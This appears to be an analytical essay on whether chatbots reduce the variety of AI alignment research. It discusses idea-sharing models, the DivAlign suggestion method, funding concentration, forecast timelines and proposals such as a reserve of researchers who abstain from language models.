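Even a model that conveys ideas perfectly between groups could make a field less varied, depending on what people do with the ideas. Suppose three groups know four ideas each, all different, so the field pursues twelve. A model then shows everyone the same six ideas, two from each group. Each researcher already knows two of the six, so they learn four new ones and know eight in total. The field still pursues twelve ideas if people add the new ones to their own, but only six if they work solely on those the model showed them.

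New ideas often come from combining old ones, so it also matters how many pairs of ideas at least one person is working with.

| | Before | People add | People replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas each researcher works on | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ideas the field pursues | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Pairs of ideas that someone can combine | 18 | 54 | 15 |

If researchers add a model's ideas to their own, the number of possible combinations triples, which is the best argument for using models to carry ideas between groups. If they instead replace their own ideas with the model's, there are fewer possible combinations than at the start, even though every researcher works on more ideas than before and probably feels better informed.

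In practice, researchers can't add ideas without taking time from others. If each researcher goes from four ideas to eight and divides her time equally, she spends half as much time on each of her original four. Every idea the model showed now gets an eighth of the field's time, and every other idea gets a twenty-fourth. The effective number of ideas falls from 12 to about 10.5, even though nobody has abandoned an idea. That is a small loss for the field, but an idea that needs a minimum amount of work might not survive on less time. The ideas the model leaves out are also likely to be less familiar.

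There is little evidence on whether people add to their existing work and ideas or replace them. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the average share of papers outside an author's main field rose from 39.7 per cent in 2022 to 44.6 per cent in 2025, but authors who were publishing more overall may not have cut work in their main field. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a model of how habits spread, in which people who let AI replace their own ideas do better individually, so the habit can become dominant even as the group loses the variety it needs.

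The same paper recommends protecting independently developed ideas until the group has had time to compare them, for example by keeping subgroups only partly connected. A research team could easily do something similar by having everyone write down their own ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

### Giving each researcher different suggestions

The six ideas in the example did so much damage in the replacing case because everybody got the same ones. DivAlign, a method Xu and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant to prevent this. A language model first summarises each researcher's past work, the tools and datasets she has built, and the problems her papers leave open. It then proposes five directions for her and scores each on whether she could carry it out, whether she knows the literature well enough to defend it, and whether it would stretch her. The direction's fit is the average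 of the three scores.

DivAlign then chooses one direction for each researcher, preferring those with a high value of

fit − 0.2 × similarity

where similarity compares the direction with the closest one already chosen for somebody else. Suppose that a researcher's best-fitting direction has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to a colleague's. Its value is 0.62. Another of her directions, with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4, has a value of 0.67, so she gets that one instead.

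Xu and colleagues tested this on the profiles of 95 AI researchers from five subfields. When each researcher got the direction that fit her best, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. DivAlign lowered this to 0.608, while the average fit fell only from 0.774 to 0.773. Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of directions from DivAlign with sets from a simpler prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred DivAlign's sets more often for breadth, distinctness and quality.

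The finding of almost no loss of fit deserves some caution, because the same small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote the directions and judged how well they fitted. The study also did not test whether anyone would pursue the suggestions. A side result suggests that the problem will persist as models improve. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, wrote the directions and each researcher got the one that fitted her best, the average similarity between nearest neighbours rose to 0.689.

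DivAlign needs to compare the suggestions for all the researchers, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do when each researcher asks separately. A fellowship programme could run it for its own fellows, although it would have less information about those who have published little.

It is also better at keeping researchers apart than at carrying ideas between them. It gives a lower score to any research direction that requires a technical approach unrelated to the researcher's own, so a mathematician in agent foundations would rarely get a suggestion that came from interpretability. A version designed to carry ideas between groups would have to give at least some researchers suggestions that fit them less well.

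### Framings that are hardly written down

Techniques are probably the easiest thing for a model to carry between groups. In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) looked at what else changes when work moves between communities. They interviewed ten researchers who publish in several fields, and nine said that adapting a paper for a new audience meant reframing its contribution. One interviewee said that nobody states a community's norms, so outsiders can only guess them by watching.

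Bhatt and colleagues had five language models rewrite the introductions of computer science papers for 11 research communities. The models nearly always moved the vocabulary closer to the new audience's. They changed most other features in the same direction whatever the audience, making the introductions shorter and harder to read, with fewer mentions of tables and figures. These models are old and some are small, so current ones may do better. The communities also scored similarly on the study's measure of framing before any rewriting, so the results can't show whether the models conveyed a framing.

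A model that conveys a field's vocabulary without its framing could do some harm, because a reader may think she has understood the field. Suppose an interpretability researcher asks a chatbot what agent foundations is about, and it answers that researchers in the field want to find the goals inside an AI system. She starts looking for a component that represents a goal. Someone from agent foundations would object that nobody has yet defined what it means for a network to have a goal, so she couldn't tell whether she had found one.

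A framing that appears in only a few forum posts is even harder for a model to carry between groups. According to *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), language models favour common patterns and cover less typical ideas thinly, and, as the title indicates, good human ideas lie in those gaps. A researcher can partly get round this by pasting the posts into the conversation, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training, but only if she knows the posts exist. If the framing exists only in conversations among three people, one of them has to write it down first. A model could help by interviewing them and drafting an account for them to correct.

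Training may also have made a model treat a framing as implausible. If raters marked down answers that took the framing seriously, the model might describe it with so many reservations that readers dismiss it, or replace it with something milder. For example, the worst-case view that future models will deceive people without any practice might become general advice to test models carefully.

Members of a small camp could test how well a model conveys their framing. They would write one explanation of it themselves, have a model write another, and give each to a different set of outsiders. The outsiders would then predict what the camp would say about several new results. If readers of the model's explanation predicted as well as readers of the camp's, the model would have conveyed the framing and not just its vocabulary.

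## Existing concentration, time left and whether narrowing can be undone

The effect of language models on alignment research depends partly on how people would choose their research directions without them. An interpretability researcher who gets a misleading account of agent foundations from a chatbot might otherwise have got a worse one from a colleague, or never have asked. The effect also depends on how soon the field needs a solution and how hard it would be to restart an agenda that had died out.

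### How researchers choose without a chatbot

John Wentworth's much-discussed *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares how most alignment researchers choose problems to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth attributes this mainly to selection, which he illustrates with two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when the evidence people can see is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, sees she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate and has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work has made advanced AI any safer.

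Wentworth thinks companies select safety researchers' views in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt the views of whichever researcher makes building it sound most acceptable.

Critics disputed the essay's assumption that the popular work misses the hard part of the problem. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems that people can make progress on, and that Wentworth was wrong about some checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a mentorship programme for newcomers. In the comments on the essay, another critic compared him to the language and vision researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching while the networks kept improving.

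The selection argument still holds despite these objections, because Wentworth allows that the easy problems may be the right ones. Researchers would crowd into problems that yield quick results whether or not those were the right problems, so the number of researchers working on a problem is poor evidence that they chose well. A language model that learned which problems are promising from the number of papers on them would be relying on the same poor evidence.

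Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the companies' influence in *What just happened?* (2026). Around 2018, safety researchers had several proposals for scalable oversight, including debate. They mostly built a simpler technique, preference training, which fed into the first chatbots. Ngo says that more principled methods were supposed to follow but hardly ever did, and that "alignment research" gradually came to include work that companies wanted for their products. His account is one participant's reading of his colleagues' motives. Paul Christiano, who worked on preference training at OpenAI, has argued that it was not very important for ChatGPT.

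A commenter from ACS, a group that studies agents made up of other agents, gives an example of the opposite choice. In early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but neither published nor pursued them. It then had trouble keeping people and getting funding. The commenter argues that nobody gets credit for work they decided not to do.

Researchers sometimes openly ask others to follow them. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its turn to practical tasks in December 2025, it also explained why it thought other interpretability researchers should do the same, according to a post quoted in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*. Discouragement can spread too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the first to promote agent foundations. According to one of Wentworth's commenters, when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many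 people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If so, this was source-led convergence with no chatbot involved, since they treated one organisation's loss of hope as evidence against ideas it had never tried.

Most of the donated money also comes from very few places. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of donors, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025, about 72 per cent of the amounts it lists. Eight funders have a figure above zero for that year, and the entropy of their shares gives an effective number of about 2.8 funders. The amounts they and five others expect to give in 2026 would raise that number to about 4.9, largely because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy plan to give much more.

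These figures are rough. Many are best guesses, some money appears twice, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers every kind of catastrophic risk. The list also leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers.

A single large funder could still support many agendas, and Coefficient made 232 of these grants in 2025. But it usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications, and 43 of its staff work in grant teams focused on AI. An agenda that those few dozen people have not heard of starts at a disadvantage. According to the bulletin's July edition, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time.

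### How success narrows a field

The largest study of how researchers crowd into a winning approach is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. In it, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from across computer science, dating from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. The coefficient stayed level for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. The rise began in the year that Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

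This concentration began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so chatbots cannot have started it. The narrowing that Bekkerman and colleagues found in computer science also began years before that release. Researchers evidently converge on a striking success even when no AI recommends it.

Lu and colleagues also tracked changes of field by labelling each author's work in each year as AI, systems or theory. They found 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81 per cent ended in AI. Moves out of AI can make up at most the other 46.19 per cent, so at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it, which is a steady but moderate shift. The paper describes the people most likely to move as mid-career, but the likelihood peaks at an age of 31.8, which its methods count from a person's first publication. That would put many of them close to 60.

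The paper's main claim is that breakthroughs use up the ideas that later ones need. Lu and colleagues treat each noun as an idea. They count a noun as active once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years below that standard, though it can become active again. The number of active nouns rose after an important image recognition network in 2012 and again after the transformer. Each time, it levelled off and then fell below the curve they had fitted to it, more steeply the second time. They see signs of a third fall since 2022 but say they have too few years of data to be sure.

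This part of the evidence is weaker. As Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out, nouns are an imperfect measure of ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words. Computing power, investment and commercial demand all grew in the same years as the transformer, so the study cannot isolate the cause. It also isn't entirely independent of the work by Hao and colleagues, because James Evans is an author of both.

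For alignment, the study is most useful for deciding what to compare chatbots with. It does not measure variety within alignment research, most of which probably falls under the single label "AI". But if a whole discipline can narrow this way when its members choose for themselves, a defender of chatbots can fairly say that even without chatbots' advice, alignment researchers would not all think independently.

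### Two conclusions from the same facts

Some people would conclude from this that models add little to the field's existing concentration. Others would say that any further loss of variety would do serious harm in a field this concentrated. An invented example shows how both could be right.

Suppose 100 people join alignment research each year. Of these, 85 join large agendas, and the other 15 spread evenly over five small agendas, each of which loses three people a year. Chatbots then persuade five of the 15 to join a large agenda. The large agendas get about 6 per cent more newcomers, which hardly anyone would notice, but the small agendas lose a third of theirs, and the remaining ten are enough to sustain only three of the five.

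The harm therefore depends little on the size of the chatbots' effect on the whole field, and mostly on how close the small agendas already are to the minimum number of researchers they need. The learning-theoretic agenda, with only three named researchers, is probably very close.

In the same example, removing chatbots would return only five people a year to the small agendas. The other 85 go where they do because of jobs, grants and reputations. Coefficient Giving could more than make up for the loss by paying for ten extra positions in small agendas.

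The example assumes that chatbots add to the existing pressure, but they might partly replace it. Wentworth says that most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. A student in a club where everyone admires interpretability might get a longer list of options from a chatbot than from her friends. But the chatbot learned from text that the same pressure helped to produce, and if each generation of models learns from a field that the last one narrowed slightly, small losses could build up. Nobody can work out from first principles which effect is larger, and both could occur in different clubs.

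### What a deadline changes

A short deadline is the usual reason for setting unconventional agendas aside. An agenda that needs twelve years of mathematics is no help if dangerous systems arrive in five. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* defends slow, basic work on neural networks but admits that such work is hard to win support for when people think there is little time.

Forecasts from 2026 differ on how much time is left. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it arrives this century. As of July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that there was roughly a 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the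 end of 2028.

These forecasts concern different events, but their range is wide enough to change what a slow agenda is worth. Suppose an agenda needs twelve years and has a 5 per cent chance of being necessary. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of having twelve years should put the agenda's chance of mattering at 0.5 per cent, while someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance should put it at 3.5 per cent. They could agree about everything in the agenda and still differ sevenfold on its value. A group of funders who can't agree on the date has a reason to fund both work that would be ready soon and work that would take longer.

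A short deadline favours whichever direction can be ready in time, which may not be the popular one. Wentworth exempts interpretability from most of his criticism, and told a commenter that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. He concludes that the field should recruit people who can attack those problems directly. Automation could also change which agendas are slow. If software can check an agenda's proofs, AI agents might speed it up more than they would speed up one that depends on long experiments.

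The argument for hedging depends on mistakes being impossible to correct. Suppose the whole field would need five years to finish either of two research directions, and exactly one is sound. The probability is 0.7 that it is A and 0.3 that it is B. If the field has only five years, it should put everyone on A for a 0.7 chance of success, because splitting people between the two would leave both unfinished.

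If the field has ten years, the answer depends on how people would find out that A had failed. If a test reveals the failure after five years, the field can switch to B and still finish in time, so putting everyone on A first does no harm. But if the failure stays hidden until a company releases a dangerous system, nobody will see a reason to switch, and the chance of success stays at 0.7 unless some people work on B anyway.

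Even then, finishing research in both directions helps only if developers can use the resulting methods together or tell which one works. A company can monitor a model's outputs and also inspect its internal workings, so one method may catch what the other misses. But it can't train one model towards two incompatible sets of goals. Hedging is therefore most useful for methods that can be used together. For methods that exclude each other, the field would also need a test of success, which it lacks.

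Ngo instead advises people to panic less about deadlines. He thinks people can nearly always find a scenario in which the work they already wanted to do is urgent. He compares such reasoning to trying to sell shares just before a bubble bursts, which is hard because it depends on what everybody else decides. His argument doesn't show that there is plenty of time, but it is a reason to distrust deadline arguments from people whose employers or careers would gain from them. The people who build and fund the popular methods are often in that position.

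### What is slow to rebuild

If the field could quickly restart abandoned agendas, it could concentrate on a few now and return to the others later. How quickly it could restart an agenda depends on what it has lost.

Ideas survive best when they are written down. In Lu and colleagues' data, a dead noun becomes active again when enough papers use it, but a word can return before anyone knows how to do the work it refers to. The paper's introduction describes how Tasmanians gradually lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In formal models, such losses happen when too few learners copy and recombine each skill. Researchers are better placed than the islanders because they have written instructions, but papers rarely record which approaches failed or how an expert recognises a promising problem.

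A three-person agenda has very few learners too. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year and nobody joins, the chance that all three have gone within five years is about 30 per cent. With six people at the start, the chance that all have gone is about 9 per cent. These figures assume that people leave independently, but if one grant pays all of them, they may all leave in the same month.

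Trained people take years to replace. Wentworth has tried to train newcomers for what he considers the hard problems and concludes that nothing substitutes for years of technical study. His standard, roughly a physicist with some postdoctoral research experience, may be too high. Some of his commenters thought that patience and a willingness to stay confused mattered more. But those qualities are also rare. One commenter noted that if good early work looks unimpressive for years, funders will struggle to decide whom to support.

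Money can return much faster. The donors on Manifund's list gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though part of the increase comes from the broader scope of Coefficient's figure. But individuals with unusual ideas can lose their route to funding. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year to individuals and new projects. The digest lists only 20 for 2025, and in August 2026 the fund announced that it was closing. A successor and other small funds now support some of the same kinds of work, but an independent researcher whose grant ended in 2025 may already have taken another job.

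Continuing to fund a small agenda would cost little compared with these totals. Suppose the field has twenty such agendas and each needs six people at $200,000 a year. Together they would cost $24 million a year, or about 1.3 per cent of what the donors expect to give in 2026. It would be harder to find 120 suitable people and to accept that most of their work will probably not produce useful results.

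### What each measure protects

Funding those positions would protect trained people and the skills they pass on. Other proposals protect different things, and some would not help a research agenda that is about to lose its last researchers.

Funding across disciplines brings in people who start from different knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does this with a pooled fund of more than £27 million, whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund. An economist or a mathematician may see a version of the problem that nobody in post-training would think of. But newcomers need time to learn the subject and may repeat old work. A fair test would be whether the funded projects differ from what existing alignment groups would have proposed, and whether anyone builds on them. Counting the disciplines funded would not be enough,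 because an economist who asks a chatbot how economics could help with alignment may get the same suggestion as every other economist.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's September 2026 call for people to found new AI safety organisations, automatically removes submissions that appear to be AI-generated. This may save staff time, but the filter responds to how a proposal reads rather than where its ideas came from. It may miss a chatbot's idea that an applicant wrote up herself, and may reject an original idea from someone who used a model to improve her English.

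Giving more people the power to fund projects protects ideas that a central committee would reject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly funds work to reduce extreme risks from AI, lets about 40 people make quick grants from personal budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. For its main round in 2026, it divided twelve part-time evaluators into three tracks. The organisers expected one track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but it recommended $31 million. Separate judges can evidently send money where the organisers did not expect, though this does not show that they chose well. The fund's chief executive said that the process caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

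Well-meant rules can also narrow a field. Several machine learning conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them very productive. The stronger the rule was, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. The researchers chose the model's settings by hand and present the result only as proof that the effect is possible. If it does occur, AI tools could strengthen it, because the people who use them most may also submit the most papers and so review the most.

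Having researchers write down their own ideas before consulting a model takes much less time, perhaps an hour each, and protects their starting points from the model's first suggestion. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, though, thinking first was not enough to keep ideas diverse once the model made suggestions, so a research group should also discuss everyone's first ideas before anyone revises them. The group would then have a record of what its members thought unaided, even if they all later preferred the model's version.

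The most drastic proposal is to keep a reserve of researchers who don't talk to language models at all. David Dalrymple, who drew up the list of orthodox alignment problems, defends it in *Dialogue* (2026), a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour, as a hedge in case models' ideas spread to their users in ways the users can't detect. Alfour suggests this might happen because spending a long time with any source changes which ideas come to mind together, what a person finds elegant, and whose reactions she imagines when she thinks. If he is right, an hour of thinking alone does little to undo the effect of talking to chatbots every day for years.

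Dalrymple's views show both the reason for a reserve and its main weakness. He now believes that recent models have learned a natural concept of goodness, which would make alignment much easier than he used to think. He says he regained confidence that such a concept exists after talking to models about it, and he acknowledges that this will make some people suspicious. If he is mistaken, other heavy users could be making the same mistake, and people outside that group would be well placed to say so. But he also thinks that existing benchmarks capture this goodness poorly and that judging it takes long experience of talking to models, so a reserve would have to assess his claim without the evidence he finds most convincing.

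The reserve would also lose whatever help the models give. If a model makes each researcher 50% more productive, the field loses as much work when 20 people abstain as ten researchers would do without a model. The loss would be smallest in parts of agent foundations that need only mathematics, and largest in work that consists of studying language models, where abstaining is close to impossible. The separation would also be incomplete, since members of the reserve would still read papers and talk to colleagues influenced by models. As in the example of ten researchers choosing between two directions, a second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent, and the reserve's errors would be only partly independent.

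A fellowship programme could run a small trial to test whether abstaining from language models changes what people choose to work on. It would take volunteers and pick half of them at random to spend their first month without the models. Researchers from several camps would then group all the proposed projects by framing, without knowing who had abstained. Comparing existing users with existing abstainers would not work, because people who dislike chatbots probably already differ from other researchers. The trial could not detect a slow change in taste that years of earlier use had already produced. Studying that would require people who had hardly used the models, and there will be fewer of them each year.
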